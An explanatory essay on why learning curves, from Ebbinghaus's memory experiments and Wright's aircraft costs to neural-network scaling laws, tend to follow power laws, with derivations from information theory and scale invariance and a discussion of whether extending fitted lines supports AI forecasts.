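# Why learning curves follow power laws, and whether the reasons support AI forecasts

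## Learning curves, power laws and exponential curves

A learning curve is a graph of performance against experience. The vertical axis shows a quantity that learning reduces, such as errors on a test, seconds needed for a task or hours of labour needed to build an aircraft. The horizontal axis shows experience, written n, which may mean practice trials, units produced, training examples or research effort. Psychologists studied such curves for memory in the 1880s, and engineers drew them for aircraft factories in the 1930s. AI developers now use them to plan the training of language models, and call the fitted formulas scaling laws.

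Learning curves from these fields tend to look alike. Improvement is fast at first and then slows, and very often each doubling of experience removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. A curve with that property is a power law. Some forecasts of AI progress extend such curves far past the last measured point, so it matters why the curves have this shape and whether the reason still applies beyond the data.

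### Two shapes on three kinds of graph

Most learning has a limit. A language model cannot predict the next word of a text perfectly, because the writer could have gone on in several ways, and no image classifier can score 100% on a test set that contains wrong labels. The error floor, or irreducible error, is the level below which error cannot fall however much experience the learner gets. The excess error, E, is whatever lies above the floor, and it is the only part that learning can remove. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, writes both of the standard formulas with the floor as a separate term. For the excess error alone they are:

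Power law: E = A × n^(−α)

Exponential curve: E = A × e^(−γn)

The constant A sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets the steepness of the power law. Doubling n multiplies E by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of n. On the exponential curve, each additional unit of experience multiplies E by e^(−γ). To reduce E by the same proportion again, a learner on an exponential curve needs the same amount of additional experience as last time, while a learner on a power law needs to multiply its total experience by a fixed factor.

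The gap opens quickly. Both curves here start at 100 and lose 20% between the first unit of experience and the second.

| Experience n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, 20% off per doubling | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
| Exponential, 20% off per unit | 100 | 80 | 51 | 21 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

On plain axes, the power law and the exponential curve both slope downward and gradually flatten, and over a short range it is hard to tell them apart reliably by eye. Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, make the difference easier to see. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic (a semi-logarithmic graph), the exponential curve becomes a straight line of slope −γ, while the power law still flattens. If both axes are logarithmic, the power law becomes a straight line, since log E = log A − α log n, and the exponential curve bends downward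 more and more steeply.

The line is straight only if E is the excess error. A plot of total error levels off near the floor even when the excess follows a perfect power law. The curve can also depart from the line at the start, where there is little data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on up to 800 pictures for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Below roughly 25 pictures per kind, the classifiers did about as well as random guessing, and the power law began only after that. They therefore sketch a learning curve with three parts: a flat start, a power law, and a second flat part at the floor, which none of their real applications had yet reached.

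### Wright's 80% curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that the graphs looked straight on logarithmic scales. The relation became known as Wright's law. Its usual form for aircraft labour is the 80% curve, in which each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. The upper row of the table above shows this curve, with the labour in the first aircraft set at 100. The exponent α satisfies 2^(−α) = 0.8, so α = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32. The labour per aircraft halves after 1/α ≈ 3.1 doublings, when the factory has built about 8.6 times as many aircraft.

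Wright's own rule was slightly different because it described the average cost of all the units so far, according to *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of costing guidance from the US Government Accountability Office. On a 90% curve of this kind, if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. The slope is the same in both versions. If the average falls as n^(−α), the total grows as n^(1−α), and once n is large the latest unit costs about (1−α) times the average. On the 80% curve, the latest aircraft therefore costs about 68% of the average, and its cost follows a parallel line below the average. Estimators who confuse the two versions will still get the rate of improvement right, but they will get the cost level wrong.

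Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller exponent for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text held back from training, and fitted α = 0.050 to its fall with the computation spent on training. Their formula has no floor, so the whole loss counts as excess. Doubling the computation removes 3.4% of the loss. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computation, and halving it again would take another factor of a million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for the size of the model and of its training data: each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. The exponent does not measure how much a model's capabilities improve when its loss falls by that amount.

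The aircraft and language-model curves are both straight lines on log-log axes, but each halving takes 8.6 times the input on the first and a million times the input on the second. Saying only that a curve follows a power law leaves out this multiple, which is the number that matters most to anyone paying for further improvement.

### Naming the horizontal axis

In machine learning, a "learning curve" may plot error against the number of training examples, the number of training steps, or the total resources spent. A training step is one small adjustment to a network's parameters. Novikov warns that claims about an exponential or power-law shape are "meaningful only with the argument explicitly specified", where "argument" means the quantity on the horizontal axis.

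The shape of a learning curve can depend on whether error is plotted against training steps or against the number of examples. On a simple bowl-shaped error surface, each training step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so error falls exponentially with steps. The same learner's error may well follow a power law when plotted against the number of examples. The first curve shows error due to unfinished training on the existing data, while the second shows error due to having too little data.

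Curves with the same shape can have very different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues fitted these four to the same kind of model, assuming in each case that the other inputs are not the bottleneck. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Horizontal axis | Exponent α | Multiple of the input that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.095 | about 1,500 |
| Model size (number of parameters) | 0.076 | about 9,000 |
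| Computation, optimally spent | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 |
| Training steps, model size fixed | 0.76 | about 2.5, for the part above that model's own floor |

Loss falls most slowly with computation because computation is proportional to model size times batch size (the amount of text processed in each step) times the number of steps, so the doublings of all three add up. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, halving the loss takes about 13.2 doublings of model size, 4.8 of batch size and 1.3 of steps. That makes 19.2 doublings of computation, or an exponent of 0.052, close to the 0.050 they measured directly.

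The bottom row also shows that whether a limit on loss is a floor depends on what the loss is plotted against. A model of fixed size cannot get below a certain loss however long it trains, but a bigger model can, so that limit is a floor on the graph against steps but not on the graph against model size. Hestness and colleagues found the same effect in machine translation when they plotted error against the amount of training data. Two models of fixed size followed power laws with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 until each reached its own floor. When the researchers instead picked the best model size for each amount of data on the same task, the power law continued further, with a projected exponent of only about 0.13.

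(The vertical axis needs naming as well. For the image classifiers, the exponent was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be right.)

Calendar time is the most troublesome horizontal axis, because the passing of time does not itself produce learning. Suppose a factory's cumulative output doubles every year. On the 80% curve, labour per unit then falls 20% a year, which is an exponential curve in time and a power law in output. If cumulative output grows more slowly, the yearly improvement shrinks even though the power law is unchanged. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that production usually grows exponentially, so the logarithm of experience rises almost linearly with time, and a regression cannot determine which of the two drives cost.

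They got round this by using data on American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs made output rise steeply and then fall. In 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 products, roughly half of the fall in cost, on average, came from experience (the product's own accumulated output) and half from a time trend independent of it. The split varied considerably between products.

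### From nonsense syllables to language models

The quantitative history starts in 1885 with the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who used himself as the subject. In *Memory*, he reports relearning nine lists of twelve nonsense syllables on six successive days, which took 158, 109, 75, 56, 37 and 31 repetitions. He noticed that the savings from one day to the next mostly shrank in roughly a geometric progression, which is an exponential curve with days on the horizontal axis, but he declined to put much weight on this. For study within a single day, the work saved a day later rose in proportion to the number of repetitions, up to a point, and then tapered off. The number of repetitions was also an imperfect measure of experience, since 38 spread over three days did as much good as 68 in one sitting.

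Wright's aircraft graphs came half a century later, though military planners had already been using the idea for at least a decade. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. In psychology, the power law of practice, which relates the time a task takes to the number of times a person has done it, dates to Snoddy's work in 1926. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, cite a task in which people pressed buttons to match a pattern of ten lights. Their times still followed a power law after more than 75,000 trials. Psychologists have since disputed whether individual learners follow the law or only their averages do.

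Researchers also found power laws for neural networks in papers published between 2017 and 2020. Hestness and colleagues found that error fell as a power law with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas existing theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Kaplan and colleagues then extended the finding to model size and computation, and some of their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

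### Extending the line

The straight line that forecasters use has held so far, but researchers have doubted it for nearly as long as it has existed. Wright's data covered fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, or about seven and five doublings. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956), a report for the RAND Corporation, Asher questioned whether the aircraft curve was straight on logarithmic axes. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Tom Viering and Marco Loog criticized the evidence for neural networks because it lacked statistical tests and comparisons with alternative formulas, and they considered the power law only a good candidate. A great deal of investment has since relied on the language-model fits, but Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of why the line was straight.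 They saw no bend in the data but knew that one must come, because text is never perfectly predictable.

A learning curve that fits well may not predict what happens when production slows, as two wartime factories show. At Boeing's main plant in Seattle, the labour needed to build a B-17 bomber fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina's regression on cumulative output fits the whole run reasonably well, with labour falling 27.9% for each doubling of output. But when the plant wound production down, the hours rose to 21,357 by December 1944, even though cumulative output was still growing and the regression implied a further fall. Labour per vehicle for Ford's M-20 armoured car also followed a nearly straight line. Monthly output of the M-20 had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 too, but labour per vehicle kept falling more or less as before. Lafond and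 colleagues report that the Boeing pattern does not generalise across their data.

Before production slowed, both plants' lines were straight, so their straightness could not show at which plant the trend would survive. Predicting that required some account of what was producing the improvement and whether it would continue. Extending a line fitted to AI training runs likewise requires a reason beyond its having been straight so far.

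## The derivation from additive information and proportional progress

One general argument for a power law treats learning as a build-up of information and rests on two assumptions. The first, additive information, is that every unit of experience adds the same amount, so the thousandth practice trial adds as much as the tenth. The second, proportional progress, is that a given percentage increase in information always cuts excess error by the same percentage. Returns then diminish because each trial adds the same amount to a growing total. The eleventh trial adds 10% to the information from the first ten, while the 1,001st adds only 0.1% to the information from the first thousand and so cuts the error by far less.

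The argument does not define information. Statisticians measure it in several ways, and the two best-known measures, Fisher's and Shannon's, accumulate differently. The derivation works for any quantity that satisfies both assumptions.

### From information to experience

Write I for the learner's information after n units of experience, I₀ for the information it had before the first unit, and i for the amount that each unit adds. Additive information is then:

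I = I₀ + i × n

For proportional progress, take a very small increase in information, dI, and the small change in excess error that follows from it, dE. The proportional change in error is α times the proportional change in information, with a minus sign because error falls:

dE/E = −α × dI/I

If α is 0.32, then 1% more information removes about 0.32% of the excess error. The next step is integration, which adds up all the small changes between the start, where the information is I₀ and the error E₀, and the present:

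ln(E/E₀) = −α × ln(I/I₀), which is the same as E = E₀ × (I/I₀)^(−α)

Error is now a power law in information. To get experience onto the horizontal axis, divide the first equation by I₀. That gives I/I₀ = 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ stands for I₀/i, and so:

E = E₀ × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α)

When n is much larger than n₀, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, and the curve is very close to E = A × n^(−α), with A = E₀ × n₀^α. This is a straight line on log-log axes. The power law and its exponent come entirely from proportional progress. Additive information makes it possible to write the law in terms of n, which people can count, instead of information, which nobody observes directly.

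### Prior experience and the bend at the start

Since n₀ is an amount of information divided by the information per unit, it is a number of units. It measures how much experience the learner would have needed to gain what it already knew at the start. A factory that has just built a similar aircraft therefore begins with a larger n₀ than a factory new to the trade.

The formula needs a term like this because A × n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero, and no real learner starts with infinite error. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that power-law probability distributions have the same problem, so they must depart from the formula below some minimum value.

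The table follows a learner with n₀ = 100, a starting error of 100 and the exponent of the 80% aircraft curve, α ≈ 0.32.

| Experience n | Information, as a multiple of I₀ | Excess error E | Cut from the latest doubling of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | |
| 10 | 1.1 | 97 | |
| 20 | 1.2 | 94 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 1.4 | 90 | 4.8% |
| 80 | 1.8 | 83 | 7.8% |
| 160 | 2.6 | 74 | 11.2% |
| 320 | 4.2 | 63 | 14.3% |
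| 640 | 7.4 | 53 | 16.7% |
| 1,280 | 13.8 | 43 | 18.2% |
| 2,560 | 26.6 | 35 | 19.0% |
| 5,120 | 52.2 | 28 | 19.5% |

The first doublings have little effect because they hardly change the total information. Going from 10 units to 20 doubles the counted experience but raises the information by only 9%. On log-log axes, the curve starts almost flat and steepens towards its final slope. Its steepness is α × n/(n + n₀), which is half the final value when n equals n₀ and 90% of it when n is nine times n₀.

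A forecaster who has data only from the early stretch will therefore be too pessimistic. A straight line through the points at 40 and 80 units, extended to 5,120, gives an error of 51, but the true value on this curve is 28. A forecaster who knows n₀ can remove the bend by plotting the error against n + n₀ instead of n.

Usually n₀ is estimated from the fit, and then its name can mislead, since a flat start has other possible causes. The image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues also began with a flat stretch, but because they were guessing at random, which is hardly a sign of prior knowledge. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives the same formula from a model in which engineers improve a product by trial and error. In that model, the constant in the place of n₀ also sets how long the early bend lasts, but it depends on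 the starting cost and on how quickly the first improvements are found. Splitting the product into more components makes the bend last longer. A good fit with a large n₀ is therefore weak evidence that the learner knew much beforehand.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose information is still additive, but each unit removes a fixed fraction of the error, however much information the learner already has. The second equation becomes dE/E = −γ × dI, without the division by I. Integrating it gives E = E₀ × e^(−γ × i × n), an exponential curve. Under proportional progress, a learner with 10,000 units of information needs 100 more to reduce its error by the same fraction as a learner with 100 units who gains one. On the exponential curve, one more unit reduces both learners' errors by the same fraction.

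Guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 works in the second way. If the player always asks whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range, each answer halves the range, however many came before. Novikov lists a closely related problem among the few settings in which machine-learning error falls exponentially with the number of examples. In that problem, the learner picks its own examples, and each one is certain to shrink the region of uncertainty by a fixed factor.

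A third rule appears in *Interactive Inference* (2025), which presents a theory of human-computer interaction meant to explain the power law of practice. In this theory, practice improves a task's signal-to-noise ratio, the information still to be processed falls with the logarithm of that ratio, and each bit takes a constant time. If the ratio grows in proportion to the number of trials, every doubling of practice saves a fixed number of seconds, whereas a power law would save a fixed fraction of the current time. A task that takes 100 seconds at first and loses 20 per doubling takes 80, 60, 40 and 20 seconds at trials 2, 4, 8 and 16, and zero at trial 32. The 80% curve also falls to 80 seconds at trial 2, but is still at 33 seconds at trial 32. *Interactive Inference* therefore presents its logarithmic curve as an approximation to the power law over a finite range of trials.

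If successive units of experience overlap, information may grow only as the square root of n rather than linearly. Proportional progress still gives a power law, but with half the exponent.

| How information grows with n | What more information does to the error | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount per unit | Same percentage cut for each percentage increase | Power law, exponent α |
| Same amount per unit | Same percentage cut for each unit of information | Exponential |
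| Same amount per unit | Same absolute cut for each percentage increase | Logarithmic, reaching zero at a finite n |
| As the square root of n | Same percentage cut for each percentage increase | Power law, exponent α/2 |
| As the logarithm of n | Same percentage cut for each unit of information | Power law |

The bottom row matters most for judging the argument. In that row, each unit of experience adds less information than the one before, and progress depends on the absolute amount of information, so both original assumptions are false. But the errors cancel because if information is b × ln n, then e^(−γ × b × ln n) equals n^(−γb), which is a perfectly straight line on a log-log plot.

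### The same curve written in terms of error

It is possible to describe the curve without mentioning information. Differentiating E = E₀ × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) and then eliminating n gives:

dE/dn = −c × E^(1+a), where a = 1/α

The constant c depends on E₀ and n₀. In this form, learning slows because the error is already low. For the 80% curve, a is about 3.1, so the saving from one more aircraft is proportional to the 4.1th power of the labour each aircraft still requires. Once that labour has halved, one more aircraft saves about a seventeenth as many hours as at the start. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to training computation, a is 20. Halving the loss then makes the next unit of computation about two million times less effective at reducing it.

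When a is zero, the equation becomes dE/dn = −c × E, whose solution is an exponential curve. The exponential is therefore the limit of the power-law family as a approaches zero. *Probability distribution and entropy as a measure of uncertainty* points out the same relation for the matching family of probability distributions. A power law with a very large exponent is hard to distinguish from an exponential over a modest range.

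Novikov obtains three classical curves from equations of this type. In the model, a learner meets equally common situations, and E is the chance that it has not mastered the next one. The curve's shape depends on how the chance of mastering a new situation changes as learning goes on.

| Chance of mastering a new situation when it comes up | Fall in E per trial | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | γ × E | Exponential |
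| Proportional to the share already mastered, 1 − E | μ × E × (1 − E) | Logistic |
| Proportional to E^a | η × E^(1+a) | Power law, exponent 1/a |

The logistic curve is S-shaped. A beginner learns slowly because they have little knowledge to build on. Progress is fastest when half the situations are mastered, and the end of the curve is nearly exponential. Learning follows a power law only if new situations become harder to master as fewer remain.

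Learning can also slow as time passes. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) starts from a learner whose skill grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its skill and the difficulty of the task, which gives an exponential curve. When the rate of learning also depends on elapsed time, the same model gives a power law. For example, if the rate falls in inverse proportion to time, then dE/dt = −α × E/t, which integrates to E ∝ t^(−α).

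The same power-law curve fits a learner whether it slows because its error is low or because it has accumulated a lot of experience. The difference shows only when something other than learning changes the error. For example, on an 80% curve with n₀ = 100, the error halves after about 760 units. If an accident then doubles the error, returning it to its starting value, a learner whose pace depends only on its error needs another 760 units to halve it again, while one whose pace depends on accumulated experience needs about 6,600. The first case fits an accident that wiped out the information the learner had gained, such as the loss of an experienced workforce. The second fits an accident that left that information intact but made the task harder.

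### The argument from scale

Another derivation of the power law uses neither information nor rates of change. Suppose that multiplying experience by λ always multiplies the excess error by the same factor, wherever on the curve the learner starts. In symbols, E(λn)/E(n) depends only on λ. If that holds for every λ, the curve has to be a power law.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves this in a few lines for probability distributions, and the proof carries over. Call the ratio g(λ), so that E(λn) = g(λ) × E(n). Setting n = 1 shows that g(λ) = E(λ)/E(1). Substituting this back gives:

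E(λn) = E(λ) × E(n)/E(1)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to λ and set λ = 1. The left side becomes n × dE/dn. The right side becomes E(n) multiplied by E′(1)/E(1), where E′(1) is the slope of the curve at n = 1. That fraction is a fixed number, and it is negative because error falls. Writing it as −α gives:

dE/E = −α × dn/n

This is proportional progress with experience in the place of information, and it integrates to E = E(1) × n^(−α).

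The proof assumes that the curve has a slope, but the theorem doesn't require this. *Principle of least effort vs maximum efficiency* (2020) proves the same theorem for any continuous curve. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the error must be proportional to the logarithm of n at all whole numbers and fractions, and continuity extends this to the points between. The theorem also holds for any curve that never rises, even if it isn't assumed to be continuous. The only exceptions to the theorem are curves too erratic to describe any learner.

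An older law, from psychology, also has two derivations. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in the nineteenth century, assumed that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) explain in *The Fechnerian Idea* that he derived this both by differentiation and from an equation relating whole ratios. Critics attacked the first derivation for generations and most readers forgot the second, but both are mathematically valid.

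The words "for every λ" carry more weight than they seem to. People usually describe learning curves by doublings, and a constant ratio for doublings alone does not force a power law. Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, analyses systems that look the same only when magnified by particular factors. The solution is then a power law multiplied by a ripple that repeats at equal intervals of log n. For example:

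E = 100 × n^(−0.32) × (1 + 0.03 × sin(2π × log₂ n))

Every doubling cuts this error by exactly 20%, from any starting point. The curve always falls and stays within 3% of the plain power law, but its local exponent varies between about 0.05 and 0.59 within each doubling. Measurements at only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units would form a perfectly straight line on a log-log plot. Somebody who measured the curve closely over half a doubling could get the slope badly wrong. Checking triplings as well as doublings would rule out such a curve, because no continuous ripple can repeat at both intervals.

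An even weaker condition is that the ratio becomes constant only in the long run. This allows a power law multiplied by a slowly varying factor such as a logarithm, as *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) describes. The factor can matter for a very long time. If the error follows n^(−0.32) × ln n, doubling n reduces the error by about 12% at a thousand units and 16% at a million, compared with 20% eventually.

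The usual reason for expecting the ratio to be constant, that no particular amount of experience is special, fails when the task has a characteristic size. In Novikov's simplest case, a learner faces K equally common situations and masters each one on first meeting it, so the share left unmastered after n trials is roughly e^(−n/K). With 1,000 situations, 1,000 trials leave 37% unmastered, 2,000 leave 14% and 4,000 leave 2%. The effect of doubling the number of trials therefore depends heavily on how that number compares with K.

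Prior experience also sets a scale. *Probability distribution and entropy as a measure of uncertainty* notes that a formula of the type (1 + x)^(−α) is not scale-invariant, and the learning curve takes this form when it includes prior experience, n₀. The argument from scale therefore applies only well beyond n₀ and before some limit of the task begins to matter.

### Whether the derivation is circular

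A sceptic can fairly object that the two-assumption argument assumes the power law it is meant to derive. Proportional progress with a constant α is already a power law relating error to information, written for small changes. Additive information then relabels the horizontal axis. If α could vary with I, any smoothly falling curve would satisfy the proportional-progress assumption. The argument therefore depends entirely on α being constant, and the derivation gives no reason why it should be.

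Novikov makes this complaint about a century of learning models, which in his view either postulate the slowing shape or build it into their equations. The same complaint could be made about the power-law row of his own table, where a power of E is put into the equation by choice. His main derivation instead starts from how often different situations occur. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, object to the shape itself. Under both the power law and the exponential, improvement slows steadily, but people's practice data sometimes clearly don't follow that pattern. They also regard the power law of practice as an artefact of averaging over people whose individual curves are closer to exponential. If they are right, proportional progress is the wrong assumption for the individual learner, even if it describes the group well.

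The gap is serious for forecasting. If an 80% curve keeps its exponent for ten doublings and the exponent then halves, the excess error after ten more doublings is 3.5% of its starting value, three times the 1.2% predicted by the straight line. There might be no sign of the change in the first ten doublings, and the derivation would not help predict it.

The best defence of the argument is that it breaks one vague expectation, that the line will continue, into two conditions that researchers can examine separately. Additive information concerns the experience, so they can test it by keeping the number of units fixed and changing what the units contain, such as by replacing new examples with repeats. Ebbinghaus in effect ran such a test when he compared repetitions spread over several days with repetitions in one sitting. The repetitions did not all add the same amount, and he could establish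 this without knowing the shape of any curve. Proportional progress concerns the learner and the task, and a theory of either can supply it. In the textbook case of averaging independent noisy measurements, probability theory fixes α at 1 for the squared error, and Fisher information is the quantity that adds up. McNerney and colleagues derive their exponent from the difficulty of finding cheaper components and the number of components that each change affects, so it stays constant as long as those two features of the design do.

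This defence holds only if somebody measures information independently of the error. A curve with exponent 0.32 could result from additive information with α = 0.32 or from information that grows as the square root of n with α = 0.64, and nobody can distinguish the two using only data on error and experience. The two explanations can still lead to different forecasts. If overlap between examples is lowering the exponent, a developer who finds less repetitive data might get a steeper curve, while one who doubles a training set with near-copies of old documents doubles n but adds almost no information.

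## Which kind of information adds up

The two standard measures of information offer a way to check the first assumption, because neither depends on how a particular learner's error falls. By Ronald Fisher's measure, independent examples all add the same amount of information, and the derivation gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1. By Claude Shannon's measure, each example usually adds less than the one before, and a learner whose examples kept adding the same amount would never improve. Neither result leads directly to the much smaller exponents of neural networks.

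### Fisher information and repeated measurement

Fisher information measures how well data distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity, or parameter. Suppose someone weighs a parcel on a scale whose readings scatter around the true weight, θ. If a slightly different θ would make the readings much less probable, the readings locate θ precisely. To turn this into a number, take the logarithm of p(x|θ), the probability of a reading x when the true weight is θ, and find its slope as θ changes. The Fisher information in one reading is the average square of that slope:

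J = average of (d ln p(x|θ)/dθ)²

When the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the slope is (x − θ)/σ² and its average square is 1/σ². A scale with a standard deviation of 20 grams gives 1/400 per reading, and one with a standard deviation of 10 grams gives 1/100, four times as much.

This quantity adds exactly. The probability of several independent readings is the product of their probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the slope of that logarithm is the sum of the readings' slopes. Each reading's slope averages zero, and the slopes are independent, so the average square of their sum equals the sum of their average squares. The information in n readings is therefore n × J, and the thousandth reading adds as much as the first. The readings must be independent because a copy of an old reading adds no information.

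Now give the learner some prior knowledge: before any weighing, it believes that θ is near some value, with variance τ². Precision is one divided by the variance. After n readings, the rules of probability give a new variance v, where:

1/v = 1/τ² + n/σ²

This is the equation I = I₀ + i × n from the previous section, with precision in place of information. The expected squared error of the best estimate is v, which is one divided by the precision, so a 1% rise in precision cuts the squared error by about 1%. Proportional progress with α = 1 therefore follows without being assumed. Rearranging gives v = τ² × (1 + n/n₀)^(−1), with n₀ = σ²/τ². The typical error in grams is the square root of v, so the exponent here is 1 or 1/2 depending only on whether the vertical axis shows squared error or typical error.

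### Learning on the job as measurement

Economists have applied the same arithmetic to factories and hospitals. In the model of Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, a worker chooses a setting z, such as the speed of a production line, before finding out the ideal setting y for that run. The ideal varies from run to run around an unknown average θ, with variance σ². Output is:

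q = A × [1 − (y − z)²]

The worker's best choice is the current estimate of θ, and every run reveals one more value of y. Expected output is then A × (1 − v − σ²), with v as in the parcel example. The σ² part of the shortfall never goes away, because the worker can't learn to predict the run-to-run variation. The rest eventually falls as 1/n.

For an activity made up of N tasks, Jovanovic and Nyarko multiply N such brackets together, so a mistake in one task spoils the work done in the others. A large N slows early progress and can make the curve S-shaped, but it does not change the final exponent, because the removable shortfall is roughly proportional to N × v once v is small.

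They fitted the model to twelve learning curves, from munitions workers in the First World War to insurance agents and a steel plant. R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, ranged from 0.56 for the insurance agents to 0.99 for one group of assembly workers at Western Electric. The hardest case was a set of about 3,100 operations to widen narrowed heart arteries. Surgeons succeeded in 56% of their first two operations and in more than 70% of those after the 112th. The basic model learned too fast and stopped too soon, with an R² of only 0.31. It reached 0.96 once they added a second component, so that the operation consisted of one simple task and a separate activity of fifty tasks. (They had also tried correlating the variation between runs, but this did not slow the improvement in output, because correlated variation is easier to predict.)

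The high R² values are weaker support than they look. The Western Electric curves have only six or seven monthly points each, and the formula has four adjustable constants. In another of the twelve cases, 115 students practised landing simulated aircraft. Jovanovic and Nyarko first estimated that the job had 6 tasks. When they also required the model to match the spread between students, the estimate rose to 77, yet R² stayed at about 0.93. A good fit is therefore little evidence of how complex the job is. Several of the fitted curves also rise too fast early on and too slowly later, as would be expected if the true final exponent were smaller than the formula's value of 1.

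In a published comment on the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches objected to its account of learning, arguing that trainees often know exactly what they want to achieve but lack teaching, practice or talent. That seems right for many manual skills. Jovanovic and Nyarko accept that a labourer may improve by getting fitter, and they hope that output then rises as if the labourer were gathering evidence. Precision still adds up in such a case, but it may have little to do with the improvement.

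### Shannon information about a parameter

In Shannon's measure, the information that data give about θ is the expected fall in the entropy of θ when the data arrive. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for an unknown quantity it is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability of the value the quantity turns out to have. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one out. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

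For the parcel, this is ½ × log₂(1 + n/n₀) bits. The table uses standard deviations of 10 grams for the learner's initial uncertainty and 20 grams for the scale's readings, so n₀ = 4.

| Readings | Precision, as a multiple of the start | Squared error | Typical error (grams) | Shannon information so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
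| 28 | 8 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 16 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each reading adds the same amount of precision. Shannon information rises by half a bit each time precision doubles, so each half bit takes twice as many readings as the one before, from 4 for the first to 32 for the fourth.

If the data bear on d unknown parameters, the uncertainty in each also shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), a gain of about ½ × ln n nats per parameter. The total is about (d/2) × ln n nats plus a constant. Differentiating this shows that the nth example adds about d/(2n) nats. With 100 parameters, the 1,000th example adds about 0.05 nats and the 10,000th about 0.005. The approximation holds only if n is much larger than d and the probabilities depend smoothly on a finite number of parameters.

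### Excess loss is the information still to come

Shannon's measure has an exact connection with one kind of error, called log loss. Suppose a learner gives probabilities for the next example. Its log loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. Language models train on this score. Suppose also that the learner is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that it starts with the correct probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them by the rules of probability.

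Because its probabilities are correct given the past examples, its expected loss on the next example is the entropy of that example given the past, H(next | past). Somebody who already knew θ would have an expected loss of H(next | past, θ). That is the floor, because what remains is pure chance. The excess loss is the difference:

excess loss = H(next | past) − H(next | past, θ)

By definition, the right-hand side is the information that θ gives about the next example once the past ones are known. Shannon information is symmetric, so it is also the information that the next example gives about θ. The ideal learner's excess loss at each step therefore equals the information about θ that it will gain from the next example.

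Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The learner gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss, so it loses 1 bit whichever side lands up. Somebody who knew the coin would lose nothing, so the excess loss is 1 bit. The toss also provides 1 bit of information, because it reveals which coin it is. After that, the learner makes no errors and gains no information.

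Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, prove that the identity also holds when summed over many steps, so the total excess loss equals the total information gained about θ. They also prove that when the examples are independent draws from the same source, the information gained per example never rises, so the ideal learner's expected loss never rises either.

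The identity implies that an ideal learner can't improve if every example adds the same amount of Shannon information. If every example gave 0.1 nats of information about θ, the excess loss would be 0.1 nats at every step. For example, when someone reads a directory of random seven-digit telephone numbers, each entry adds about 23 bits to their knowledge of the directory, but they get no better at guessing the next number.

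The identity implies an excess log loss of about d/(2n) for d parameters, a power law with exponent 1. Fisher's measure gives the same result. With one parameter, a small estimation error δ raises the log loss by about ½ × J × δ², and the average of δ² is about 1/(nJ). J cancels in the product, leaving 1/(2n). Noisier data raise the floor in this case but leave the excess log loss for a given n unchanged.

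If the Shannon information is I = (d/2) × ln n, then this curve, d/(2n), equals (d/2) × e^(−2I/d). Each nat therefore removes the same fraction of the excess, as in the bottom row of the previous section's table of assumptions.

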